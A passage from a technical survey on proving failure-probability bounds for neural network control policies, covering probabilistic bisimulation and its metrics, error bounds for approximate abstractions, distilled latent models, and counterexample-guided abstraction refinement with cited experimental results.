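The labels give two classes, {A, B, C, D} and {F}. A and B never move straight to F, while C and D do so with probability 0.2, so the first class splits into {A, B} and {C, D}. In the next round, A and B both move to {C, D} with probability 0.1, and C and D both return to {A, B} with probability 0.8, so no class splits further. The rows for A and B are quite different, but only in how they divide probability among states within each class.

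The result is the three-state model from earlier (Safe, Risky, Failed), with each interval replaced by its upper limit. The probability of failing within three steps is therefore 0.038 from both A and B, and this time the figure is exact. For an MDP, Ferns and colleagues give the running time of the procedure as the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. The procedure also needs the whole large model as input.

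### What the merged model preserves

The merged model gives the right probability for any event that the labels can express, such as failing within three steps or reaching a goal before failing. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) describes running a model checker on the merged model instead of the original as a key use of bisimulation. The merged model loses any information that the labels leave out. For example, the three-state model can't give the probability of visiting C, because it no longer distinguishes C from D.

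Merging bisimilar states of an MDP preserves the best and worst probabilities over all policies, but a trained agent follows one policy, which may choose different actions in two bisimilar states. If a network brakes in one and accelerates in the other, the two states can have different failure probabilities. To verify the network, one has to fix its policy first and then look for bisimilar states in the resulting Markov chain.

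### Why a neural network leaves little to merge

If the chain changes slightly, so that B moves to D with probability 0.07 instead of 0.06 and stays put with probability 0.59, then B enters {C, D} with probability 0.11 and no longer belongs in the same class as A. C and D then separate too, because C returns to A and D returns to B. All five states end up in classes of their own, although the three-step failure probability from B rises only from 0.038 to 0.041.

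Ferns and colleagues call exact bisimulation "too stringent" for this reason, and add that the probabilities in a model are usually estimates. Any difference in reward, however small, also separates two states, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out.

The action probabilities of a softmax policy vary continuously with the state, so two distinct states rarely have exactly the same probabilities. A network avoids this problem if it picks one fixed action throughout a region or is trained on whole cells, as in the work of Yang and colleagues. But the states in the region still move to different successors, and those successors must be bisimilar too. Each round of splitting divides the space along the previous round's boundaries, traced back through the dynamics, and in a continuous space the splitting may never end. Exact merging mainly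 removes redundancy, such as a variable that affects nothing or a symmetry. A symmetry helps only if the network treats symmetric states identically, which ordinary training does not ensure.

### Matching in one direction

Simulation, which is weaker than equivalence, is enough for an upper bound on failure. A state $t$ *simulates* a state $s$ if it has the same label and can match every move of $s$ with a move of its own, so that the outcomes pair off and each outcome of $t$ simulates its partner. The state $t$ may also have moves that $s$ cannot match.

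In the altered chain, we can replace A and B with a single state that offers a choice between entering the risky class with probability 0.10 and entering it with probability 0.11. This state simulates both A and B, but neither simulates it. Its worst-case failure probability over three steps is 0.0416, slightly above the true values of 0.038 and 0.041. Sound interval models use the same one-way matching, so they can merge states when bisimulation cannot.

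### Measuring the distance between states

Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a distance $d$, which is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar:

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big(c_R\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+c_T\,W_d\big(P_{s,a},P_{s',a}\big)\Big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $W_d$ is the Kantorovich (or Wasserstein) distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Natural weights are $c_R=1-\gamma$ and $c_T=\gamma$, where the discount factor $\gamma<1$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Since $d$ appears on both sides, it is computed by starting from $d=0$ and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances settle. With these weights, the best achievable values $V^*$ of two states satisfy $(1-\gamma)\,|V^*(s)-V^*(s')|\le d(s,s')$. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State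 Spaces* (2005, put online in 2012), by the same researchers, extends the approach to continuous state spaces.

For safety, labels matter more than rewards. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) uses a version of the distance that is 1 if the two states' labels differ and $\gamma W_d$ otherwise. This distance is an upper bound on the difference between the states' *discounted* failure probabilities, in which a failure at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. In the altered chain, with $\gamma=0.99$, the distance between A and B is about 0.005, and their discounted failure probabilities are 0.641 and 0.643. The small distance shows that the two states are nearly interchangeable, which exact bisimulation cannot show.

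However, Ferns and colleagues report that the work of computing these distances grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of states, so solving the original model directly would usually take less work. They illustrated the method on a grid of 25 cells and noted that computing every pairwise distance was not practical. A variant that uses total variation instead of the Kantorovich distance ran 100 to 10,000 times faster, but at high discount factors it went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance increased.

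### How a small mismatch grows

Suppose someone merges states that are only approximately alike. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest *total variation* distance between the true chances of the next abstract state and the merged model's chances, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Let all values lie between 0 and 1, as discounted failure probabilities do, and let $e$ be the largest error in any value. One step adds at most $\varepsilon$ for the wrong chances and at most $e$ for the wrong values at the successors, and the discount shrinks both:

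$$e\le\gamma(\varepsilon+e),\qquad\text{so}\qquad e\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A reward mismatch of $\varepsilon_R$ per step would add $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 0.099, which allows a true failure probability as high as nearly 0.11 when the reported one is 0.01.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of bound the simulation lemma, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that its usual form is looser than necessary. The tight bound grows sublinearly with the transition mismatch. In the worst case here, the merged model never fails, while the real system fails with probability 0.001 at every step. The discounted failure probability is then $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)$, or about 0.090. This is only about one percentage point below 0.099, so most of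 the looser bound reflects an error that can occur.

A discount of 0.99 gives most of the weight to roughly the first hundred steps. Without discounting, the same worst case gives an error of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$ over $k$ steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 0.095 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000. To keep the error at 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the mismatch $\varepsilon$ must be about one in 100,000. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) has an example with the same numbers, in which an ideal padlock that never opens replaces a real one that an attacker might open by guessing.

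Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a tight bound of this kind for approximately bisimilar states. They also show that under another definition of approximate bisimilarity in the literature, the error in the probability of reaching a state can go to 1 in two steps for any $\varepsilon>0$.

*Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) observes that its error bounds approach 1 exponentially fast over time, while the actual error usually stays much lower. The calculation counts the maximum error at every step, even for runs that have reached the goal state and can add no more error. Someone who needs a proof still can't rely on the lower error, because it is not guaranteed.

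With $\gamma=1$, the formula may have infinitely many solutions, so it may not even define a unique distance. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, instead define the distance as the value of a game. The first player tries to expose a difference by picking one of the two states and an action there. The second player answers with an action at the other state and chooses how to pair off the successors. The first player collects the difference in reward, and play continues from the next pair. The value is unique but can be infinite, and Zurek and colleagues also develop one-way distances that stay finite in more cases.

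### Training the small model and a simpler policy together

The methods so far start from a known large model, but Delgrange and colleagues assume only that the agent can run in its environment. They record the behavior of an already trained policy and train several networks on the record. An encoder $\phi$ turns each state into a string of bits, called the abstract or *latent* state. In the 2021 experiments the strings had 9 to 16 bits, giving 512 to 65,536 possible latent states. Some of the bits record the state's labels, so a safe state cannot be merged with a failed one. A second network predicts the probability of each possible next latent state. A third learns a *distilled* policy, which imitates the original but takes only the latent state as input.

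Two losses measure how well the latent model fits the environment. The reward loss is the average difference between the real reward and the latent model's. The transition loss $L_P$ is the average total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next latent state. Both averages are over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. By the same argument as before, the average error in a discounted failure probability is at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$.

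Nobody knows the real chances, so $L_P$ itself is out of reach. Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it from $T$ recorded steps, with $a_t$ for the distilled policy's action:

$$\hat L_P=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[1-\bar P\big(\phi(s_{t+1})\mid\phi(s_t),a_t\big)\Big].$$

They set the precision at 0.01 and the confidence at 99.5%, which requires about 33,400 steps by their formula. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent observations. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so the count is right only for steps drawn independently from the long-run distribution.

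The resulting PAC guarantee carries results about the distilled policy in the latent model over to the same policy in the real environment. It doesn't cover the original policy, so a user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the distilled one instead. The guarantee also holds only on average. Delgrange and colleagues have a bound for individual pairs of states with the same latent state, but it divides by how often the agent visits those states. This makes it useless for rarely visited states, where the failures of a generally safe agent tend to start.

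*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improved the training. The earlier version optimized a substitute for the losses and tended to collapse, with the encoder sending every state to the same latent state. The newer version puts the losses directly into the training objective and distills policies up to ten times faster. The distilled policies recovered the original performance and sometimes exceeded it, but policies that were very sensitive to noise, as in robotics simulations, were hard to distill. The table below gives the results for five standard control tasks with $\gamma=0.99$, and its last column multiplies the transition loss by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=99$.

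| Task | State variables | Latent states | Transition loss | Failure probability in latent model (discounted) | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

All five bounds are vacuous because they exceed 1, the largest possible error in a probability. To bring the error below 0.1, the transition loss would have to fall to about 0.001, 130 times lower than the best result here. Some of the loss comes from how it is estimated. If the latent model correctly predicts two successors with probability one half each, the true loss is zero but the estimate is 0.5. Merging continuous states into a few thousand groups creates a lot of such randomness, even where the real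 dynamics are deterministic.

The latent models may still be good. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted return from the starting state in the latent model with the average return in the real environment. The gaps ranged from 0.04 to 4.3, on a scale where returns can differ by up to 100. These gaps are estimates of how well the model fits, and they concern reward rather than failure. Discounting also gives late failures less weight. If every CartPole failure came at step 200, a discounted probability of 0.032 would correspond to an ordinary probability of 0.24.

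A later paper, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), describes current estimates of abstraction error as "conservative and often static", because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. Its example is a delivery robot that learned its model in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe despite having no data on the forklifts there.

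### Distances as a training signal

Much of the recent work on bisimulation distances aims instead to help agents learn faster from complicated inputs such as images. An encoder learns to place two observations close together if they lead to similar rewards and futures, so that the agent can ignore irrelevant detail. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proves bounds on the difference in value between states that are close in the exact distance for a given policy. The trained encoder only approximates that distance, so using these bounds for verification would also require a bound on the approximation error over all the relevant states.

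Even a perfect encoder of this kind couldn't be used to prove anything about safety unless the rewards reflected safety. If a collision changes neither the agent's immediate reward nor its later rewards, the state just after a collision can be at distance zero from a safe one. The label-preserving encoders of Delgrange and colleagues rule this out by construction.

### Merging histories for an agent with limited memory

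An agent that doesn't see the full state has to act on its history of observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, asks which histories can be merged when the agent has little memory. The classical Myhill–Nerode theorem concerns machines that read strings of symbols. Merging all beginnings that no continuation can tell apart gives the smallest machine that accepts the same strings. Nixon replaces the continuations with controllers that have at most $m$ internal memory states and run for at most $T$ steps. Two histories of equal length are equivalent if they lead to the same distribution of future observations under every such controller.

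Nixon proves that merging equivalent histories gives a unique smallest model that reproduces what every controller in the class would observe. If the controllers may also take the time step into account, the merged model preserves the expected value of anything that depends only on the observations and actions, including the probability of a failure that shows up in the observations. This guarantee does not cover failures that depend on the hidden state and don't show up in the observations. For those, Nixon has only an approximate bound, which is vacuous in the standard test problem. These results all assume a known, finite model of the environment.

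The standard test problem is Tiger, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. For ten steps and one memory state, merging reduced 2,047 histories to 1,024 classes. Of those histories, 1,024 have the full length of ten observations, and these merge into a single class because nothing follows them. The other 1,023 must therefore all have stayed separate. The same arithmetic explains the exact class counts in the grid-navigation tests, so in both problems exact merging combined only histories with no steps left. Finding the best policy for Tiger took about one second using the original model and 20 minutes using the merged one.

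Merging with a tolerance gave a larger reduction, from 85 histories to 4 classes on a grid of nine cells with three steps. In that experiment, the best policy for the merged model was also the best for the original. The problem was very small, however, and the computation Nixon's procedure needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

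## What happens when the abstraction is too coarse to prove anything?

When the upper bound from an abstraction exceeds the permitted failure probability, either the system is unsafe or the cells are too large. Smaller cells might settle the question, but in a system with six state variables, halving every cell along every axis multiplies the number of cells by 64. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) splits only the cells that cause false alarms. A program searches the abstract model for a failure and checks whether the concrete system can fail in the same way. If it can, the failure is real. If not, the failure is a *spurious counterexample*, and the program splits a cell to rule it out, rebuilds the abstract model and searches again.

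### One false alarm and one split

The method comes from hardware verification, where the question is whether a system can reach an unsafe state at all, and probabilities play no part. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, illustrate it with a system of 12 states, numbered 1 to 12, in four cells of three states each. Suppose the system starts in state 1, 2 or 3, and states 10 to 12 are unsafe. The abstract model has a transition between two cells whenever some state in one can move to some state in the other. It contains the path

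$$\{1,2,3\}\to\{4,5,6\}\to\{7,8,9\}\to\{10,11,12\}.$$

To check this path, the program works out which concrete states the system can be in after each step. The system can reach states 4, 5 and 6, but from there it can reach only state 9 in the third cell, and state 9 has no transition to the fourth. The abstract model has that last transition only because of state 7, which the system can't reach along this path, so the counterexample is spurious.

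The split must therefore separate 7 from 9. State 8 could go with either, since the system doesn't reach it on this path and state 8 has no transition to the unsafe cell. Clarke and colleagues' program puts 8 with 7, which gives the cells {7, 8} and {9}. In the new model the path stops at {9}, and no transition leads from {4, 5, 6} to {7, 8}. If the system has no other route to 7 or to the unsafe states, these five cells are enough to prove it safe.

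In a realistic system, with many variables and many states like 8, finding the split that adds the fewest cells is NP-hard, so the program looks for a reasonably good one instead. The loop must end, because there are finitely many states and a cell with one state can't be split. It can also end after a few steps. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), the journal version, reports a test on a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 500 latches, which two other model checkers had failed to verify. The program found a subtle error in the design after three refinement steps.

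### Why probability makes the check harder

In a model without probabilities, a single path to an unsafe state is a complete counterexample. If the requirement is that the probability of failure is at most 0.05, one path is rarely enough, because each path may be very unlikely. In *Probabilistic CEGAR*, Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang (2008) therefore define a counterexample as a starting cell and a rule for resolving the abstract model's choices, under which the total probability of the unsafe paths exceeds the limit.

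Their method applies to programs whose random steps have known probabilities, so the abstraction needs no probability intervals. If a step increases $x$ by 1 with probability 0.9 and resets it to 0 with probability 0.1, the abstract transition has the same two probabilities. The concrete state determines only which cells the two outcomes land in. The abstract model is therefore an ordinary MDP with one choice for each possible combination of landing cells, and the bound is computed for the worst choice every time.

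There may be infinitely many unsafe paths, because the system can go round a loop any number of times before failing. The program lists them from most to least probable and stops once their total probability exceeds the limit, which always happens after finitely many paths. It checks each path much as in the 12-state example. But even if the concrete system can follow every listed path, the counterexample may still be spurious, because the paths may need different starting states.

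Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the list contains path A, with probability 0.04, and path B, with probability 0.03. Their probabilities add up to 0.07, which exceeds the limit. But the concrete system can follow A only if it starts with $x\le1$, and B only if it starts with $x\ge2$, so from any one starting state the two paths contribute at most 0.04 to the failure probability.

Let $p$ be the limit, $m$ the largest total probability that the listed paths can have from a single starting state, and $r$ the total probability of the unsafe abstract paths not yet listed. If $m>p$, the failure is real. If $m+r\le p$, it is spurious. In the example, $m=0.04$, so the counterexample is spurious if $r=0.005$. If $r=0.02$, neither condition holds, and the program has to list more paths, which reduces $r$.

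To find $m$, the program works backwards along each path to find the condition a starting state must meet for the path to be possible. A solver then looks for the starting state for which the conditions it meets have the largest total probability. This is a MAX-SMT problem, in which the solver maximizes the total weight of the logical constraints it satisfies, given that some may conflict. If the counterexample is spurious, the program adds a condition that separates the starting states, here $x\le1$. Hermanns and colleagues note that this is a heuristic and may not remove the counterexample immediately.

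One of the paper's small examples shows the whole refinement loop. A counter $i$ starts at 0 and takes at least three increments to reach $N$, because $N>2$. The initial abstraction records whether $i=0$ and whether $i<N$, but not how far $i$ is from $N$. Two increments can therefore be enough in the abstract model, and the bound on the failure probability is 1. The most likely unsafe path, with probability 0.81, reaches $N$ in two increments, which the real program cannot do. Analyzing this path produces the condition $i<N-1$, and with that condition added, the next abstraction is precise enough to prove the required limit of 0.3.

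### Putting the network into the query

In these examples, the program can determine directly how the system moves. With a learned agent, it must also determine which action the network takes. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced *policy predicate abstraction* for this purpose. As in the 2026 method mentioned earlier, each abstract state groups the states that satisfy the same linear conditions, or predicates, so $n$ conditions produce up to $2^n$ abstract states. The program builds only those that the agent might reach from its starting states by following its policy. Vinzent and colleagues found that the method is impractical without this restriction.

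For each possible abstract transition, the program asks a solver whether any concrete state makes it happen. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the only condition is $x\ge y$, and an action that requires $x\ge y$ reduces $x$ by 1. Can this action lead from a state where the condition holds to one where it fails? The query is

$$x\ge y,\qquad x'=x-1,\qquad x'<y,$$

together with the limits on the variables. The solver finds $x=y=1$, so the transition goes into the model.

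The query for a policy also encodes the network. Each ReLU unit adds an if-then-else constraint, and further constraints require the output for the action being checked to exceed all the others. If the network selects this action only when $x\ge y+2$, the extended query has no solution. The transition is then removed from the model because the agent never takes it, even though the system without the policy allows it.

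Each query covers a single decision, so it contains one copy of the network. *Bounded model checking* instead covers a whole sequence of steps in one query, which needs a copy for every step and quickly becomes too large. Even queries with one copy are hard to solve, so the program tries easier queries first. It may leave the network out, or check only whether the network picks the action anywhere in the cell. It may also let the variables take fractional values, which makes the query suitable for the network verifier Marabou. If the easier query has no solution, neither does the exact one. If Marabou finds a solution with $x=2.5$, the program tries $x\le2$ and $x\ge3$ separately, and keeps splitting this way until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

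The 2022 method required the user to supply the list of conditions. With too few conditions, the cells are large and each query about the network takes a long time, but with too many, the number of abstract states explodes. Running times were shortest somewhere in between, at a number nobody could know in advance. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) criticizes the need to supply conditions by hand and adds that the method requires full access to the network and a formal model of the task.

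### Splitting where the network decides otherwise

In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) used CEGAR to find the conditions automatically. They had to handle a new kind of false alarm, in which the system could follow the abstract path but the network would choose a different action somewhere along it.

Suppose the path requires the action "decrease $x$" in some cell. The run that the program is checking enters the cell at $x=3,\ y=1$, where the network picks another action. The abstract model contains the transition because the network does pick "decrease $x$" at another state in the cell, $x=5,\ y=1$, called the *witness*. *Witness splitting* adds the condition $x<5$, which separates the two states. The network's decision boundary may lie anywhere between them and need not be straight, so this condition only approximates it,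 and the program may have to split again. A follow-up, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), looks for conditions suited to the particular policy.

A condition at the point of disagreement helps only if the abstraction can also track it through the earlier steps, so the program traces it back through them. If the previous step decreased $x$ by 1, then $x<5$ holds afterwards exactly when $x<6$ held before, so the program adds $x<6$ to the list too.

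Vinzent and colleagues also tried an alternative that separates the single state $x=3,\ y=1$ from all the others. This was faster on some easy problems, but witness splitting solved three more problems overall. Witness splitting proved 14 of 27 policies safe, found real failures in six, and left seven undecided after 12 hours. The methods in nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, also found real failures but proved none of the policies safe. The largest successful proofs used over 120 conditions, though progress usually stalled at around 80. All these proofs treat chance events as if an opponent controlled them, so "safe" means that the agent can never reach an unsafe state, whatever the outcomes of those events.

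### Four ways for a counterexample to be spurious

That standard is too strict for a task in which any block may slip with some small probability. In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues combined policy predicate abstraction with the probabilistic loop of Hermanns and colleagues. The counterexample is again a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the limit. It can be faulty because a path is impossible or because the paths have no common starting state, and either fault can now come from the system or from the network.

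| Why the counterexample is spurious | What the program adds |
|---|---|
| The system can't follow one of the paths under any policy | Conditions traced back along the path from the point where it breaks |
| The system could follow the path, but the network picks other actions | Conditions that separate the state reached from the witness |
| The system can follow each path, but no single starting state allows enough of them | Limits on the variables that separate the starting states |
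| The network follows each path from some starting state, but no single starting state works for all of them | The same kind of limits, using starting states from which the network does follow the paths |

To separate starting states, the program collects one state for each path or group of paths, sorts the values of each variable in those states, and adds a condition at every value except the largest. If $x$ is 1, 4 and 6 in the collected states, the new conditions are $x\le1$ and $x\le4$. The program runs the checks without the network first because they take less work.

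The program checks only approximately for a common starting state under the network, because finding the best one exactly would be a MAX-SMT problem with a neural network inside it, for which few solvers exist. It takes one set of paths with enough total probability and checks whether the network follows all of them from one state. If no such state exists, another set might still have worked, so the program can classify a real failure as spurious and split a cell unnecessarily.

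This mistake wastes time but can't produce a wrong verdict. The program reports "safe" only if the worst case in the abstract model is within the limit, and soundness then guarantees that the agent is within it too. It reports "unsafe" only after finding a starting state from which the network actually follows paths with enough total probability to exceed the limit. The loop must end because every refinement separates at least two concrete states that were previously together, and the state variables are bounded whole numbers, so there are finitely many states. In the worst case, every concrete state ends up in its own cell, which makes the abstraction exact but as large as the original system. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the loop will end in a reasonable time.

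### What the 2026 experiments achieved

The program can also search for the failure probability itself instead of testing one fixed limit. It starts with a limit of 0 and moves it in steps of 0.05, up after a real counterexample and down after a proof. Each result tightens a lower or an upper bound, and the search stops when the two are at most 0.05 apart. An interval from 0.17 to 0.19 means that, under the least favorable behavior of the environment, the failure probability is at most 0.19 from every starting state and at least 0.17 from some starting state. Both bounds are proved for the given model and cover runs of any length.

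Vinzent and colleagues ran the search on 32 combinations of task and network, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each combination. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. In the block-stacking tasks, a block may fall onto the table, and too many blocks on the table count as a failure. In a sliding-tile puzzle, tiles may slip into forbidden positions. In the Transport task, a truck carrying more than one package may drop one. The table gives some of the results.

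| Task | Units per hidden layer | Bounds on worst-case failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| Transport | 16 and 32 | 0.1 to 1 | not finished |

Sixteen of the 32 runs finished. In ten of these, the upper bound was 1, which is vacuous by itself, but the lower bound was at least 0.95. This showed that these policies are almost certain to fail in the worst case, which is useful to know before deploying them. The other six finished runs gave informative upper bounds, all for tasks with four or six blocks. Five more runs hit the time or memory limit with an interval narrower than 0.3. Of the remaining 11, ten ended with an interval of 0.1 to 1, including all four Transport runs.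 For these policies, the program proved only that they can fail with a probability of at least 0.1.

In the rows for four blocks, widening the network from 16 to 32 units per layer added 15 seconds, and widening it from 32 to 64 added more than two hours. Almost none of this time went into analyzing counterexamples. Counterexamples were the problem in other runs. In eight of them, the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths to exceed the limit, and six of those eight didn't finish.

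Verification was also harder for policies with an action filter, a common training aid that lets the network choose only among actions that are possible in the current state. The filter simplifies learning, but it complicates the queries and tends to produce many unlikely paths. Nine of the 13 filtered policies hit the limits.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers, and only Storm solved any instances. On one with six blocks and 16 units per layer, it took 180 seconds, more than twice as long as the new method. The comparison shows the value of treating the network separately, although some of the tools don't support real-valued variables and had to use a rounded version of the network.

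### Refinement in continuous spaces

Position and speed are continuous, so the argument that the loop must end no longer holds. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* develops *specification-guided* refinement for interval Markov chains. This method compares the best and worst cases that the intervals allow and splits the cells that contribute most to the difference, without checking whether a particular failure is real.

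A cell is undecided if its interval of possible probabilities contains the required probability. From each undecided cell, the program follows the paths of the best-case chain and drops any path whose probability falls below a cutoff. It adds to the score of each cell it passes through, based on how much splitting that cell might reduce the uncertainty. It then halves the highest-scoring cells along their longest side, recomputes the intervals and repeats until the undecided cells occupy a small enough share of the space.

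The test system was a switch with two state variables, two stable positions and random disturbances. It had no neural network. For one requirement, the program took 12 rounds and just under two hours, and finished with 3,531 cells. For another, it took 13 rounds and three and a quarter hours, and finished with 4,845. The splits fell in different places for the two requirements, even though the dynamics were the same. In one case they clustered around the boundary of the region from which the system could reach certain states, and in the other around a region that determined whether the system met the requirement. Bacci and Parker's method, which splits cells by probability spread, can't adapt to the requirement in this way.

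The intervals only need to be narrow enough to show whether each cell meets the limit on failure probability. If the limit is 0.7, a cell with a failure probability between 0.2 and 0.6 needs no further work, but a cell with a range of 0.69 to 0.71 is undecided. Small errors therefore don't guarantee that most of the space is decided, and a crude abstraction can be enough to decide nearly all of it.

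### When a split tightens the bound

Splitting a cell can temporarily make an interval model's bound worse. Suppose a cell contains two kinds of concrete state, and both move into a dangerous cell with probability exactly 0.4. One kind moves into two safe cells with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and the other with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. The chance of entering the dangerous cell in one step is at most 0.4. Suppose the program then splits the dangerous cell in half, and one kind of state reaches the halves with probabilities 0.35 and 0.05, and the other with 0.05 and 0.35. Each half gets an upper limit of 0.35. The safe cells' lower limits add up to only 0.2, so the intervals allow a total of 0.7 for the two halves, and the bound rises from 0.4 to 0.7. It returns to 0.4 once the program also splits the original cell to separate the two kinds of state. Until then, a verifier can keep using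 the old bound, which is still proved.

In policy predicate abstraction, by contrast, adding a condition can't raise the bound, because each outcome keeps its exact probability and the new condition only removes possibilities from the abstract model. But the bound may not change for many rounds, because it is the maximum over all the abstract model's choices. It falls only when the program has eliminated every counterexample that reaches that maximum.

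How much refinement helps depends largely on how much of the system matters to the requirement. Hermanns and colleagues tested a wireless network protocol in which stations wait longer after each collision, up to a maximum. When they raised this maximum by one step, the full model grew from 5.2 to 12.6 million states, and the model checker PRISM took 302 seconds instead of 93. The abstraction stayed at about 34,000 states and took 88 seconds instead of 72. The requirement concerned the chance that a station's waiting counter reaches 3, so refinement never had to distinguish higher values.

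A file transfer protocol gave the opposite result. For one requirement, eight rounds of refinement added conditions until the abstraction had about 10,000 states, as many as the original. PRISM solved the original in 26 seconds, while the refinement loop took 91. Apparently almost every detail of the protocol affected the answer, so the loop rebuilt the full model.

The margin between the limit and the true failure probability also affects how long a proof takes. For one policy with four blocks, Vinzent and colleagues found a worst-case failure probability between 0.27 and 0.28. Proving that it was at most 0.5 took 399 seconds, and proving that it was at most 0.3 took 805. A tight limit leaves little room for imprecision, so the program has to remove more of it.

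### Retraining the controller instead

No refinement can bring a sound bound below the true failure probability. If a counterexample is real, the controller has to change. Trainify, a framework from 2022, makes this part of the training. It trains a network on abstract states, then checks the required properties. If it finds a counterexample, it splits the abstract states further and trains again, repeating until all the properties hold. The finished controller comes with a proof of those properties, and the framework works with standard training algorithms such as deep Q-learning.

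Like the abstract training of Yang and colleagues, this approach can't verify an existing network. It can also be slow, because each round needs a full verification run and may yield only one counterexample to train on. The argument that the loop must end doesn't apply either, because it assumes a fixed policy, and retraining can remove one failure and introduce another.

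## What if the agent's surroundings are known only from data?

The bounds on neural network controllers all start from a formula for how the world responds to an action. Nobody has an exact formula for a drone in gusty wind or a car that sees the road through a camera, but there may be many recordings. Researchers use these recordings to train a second network that predicts the next state, to count how often the system moves from one cell to another, or to measure how often the agent's perception is wrong.

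### A network in place of the formula

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, take a network $f_a$ that has learned from data to predict the next state under action $a$. They assume that the next state scatters around this prediction with Gaussian noise of a known size:

$$x_{k+1}=f_a(x_k)+v_k,\qquad v_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma).$$

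To bound the chance of moving from cell $c$ to cell $c'$, the program first bounds the network's outputs over $c$ by *convex relaxation*, which encloses each output between two linear functions that are valid throughout the cell. Linear functions reach their extremes at corners, so the program evaluates them only there and draws a box around the results, which must contain the prediction. Gaussian noise is densest at its center, so the chance of landing in $c'$ is highest if the prediction is at the point of the box nearest the middle of $c'$, and lowest if it is at the farthest point.

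Suppose there is one state variable, $c'$ runs from 1 to 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prediction lies between 0.5 and 1.2. The interval for the chance of landing in $c'$ then runs from 0.157, for a prediction of 0.5, to 0.601, for a prediction of 1.2.

The largest test had five state variables and networks with five hidden layers of 100 units. It took about two hours on a laptop processor and ended with about 15,000 cells. The resulting bounds are proved only for the equation above, not for the machine that produced the data. Adams and colleagues do not bound the difference between the equation and the machine.

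If the prediction is wrong by even a tenth of a standard deviation, the true and modeled distributions of the next state differ by 0.04 in total variation. The error in a failure probability could then reach 0.33 after ten steps, by the formula given earlier for accumulated mismatch, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$.

### Counting where the samples land

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the trusted part of the formula. It covers linear systems whose parameters are known to lie within certain limits, such as a drone with a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The distribution of the noise is unknown, but $N$ independent samples of it are available.

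For each noise sample, the program computes a box containing every next state that the permitted parameters allow. It then counts the boxes that lie wholly inside the target cell, $N_{\text{in}}$, and those that at least touch it, $N_{\text{touch}}$. The upper limit on the transition probability is

$$\hat P=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{N_{\text{touch}}}{N}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted chance that this limit is wrong. The lower limit $\check P$ is 0 if $N_{\text{in}}=0$. Otherwise it is the solution of

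$$\frac{\beta}{N}=\sum_{i=N_{\text{in}}}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\check P^{\,i}(1-\check P)^{N-i}.$$

Both limits hold together with probability at least $1-2\beta$.

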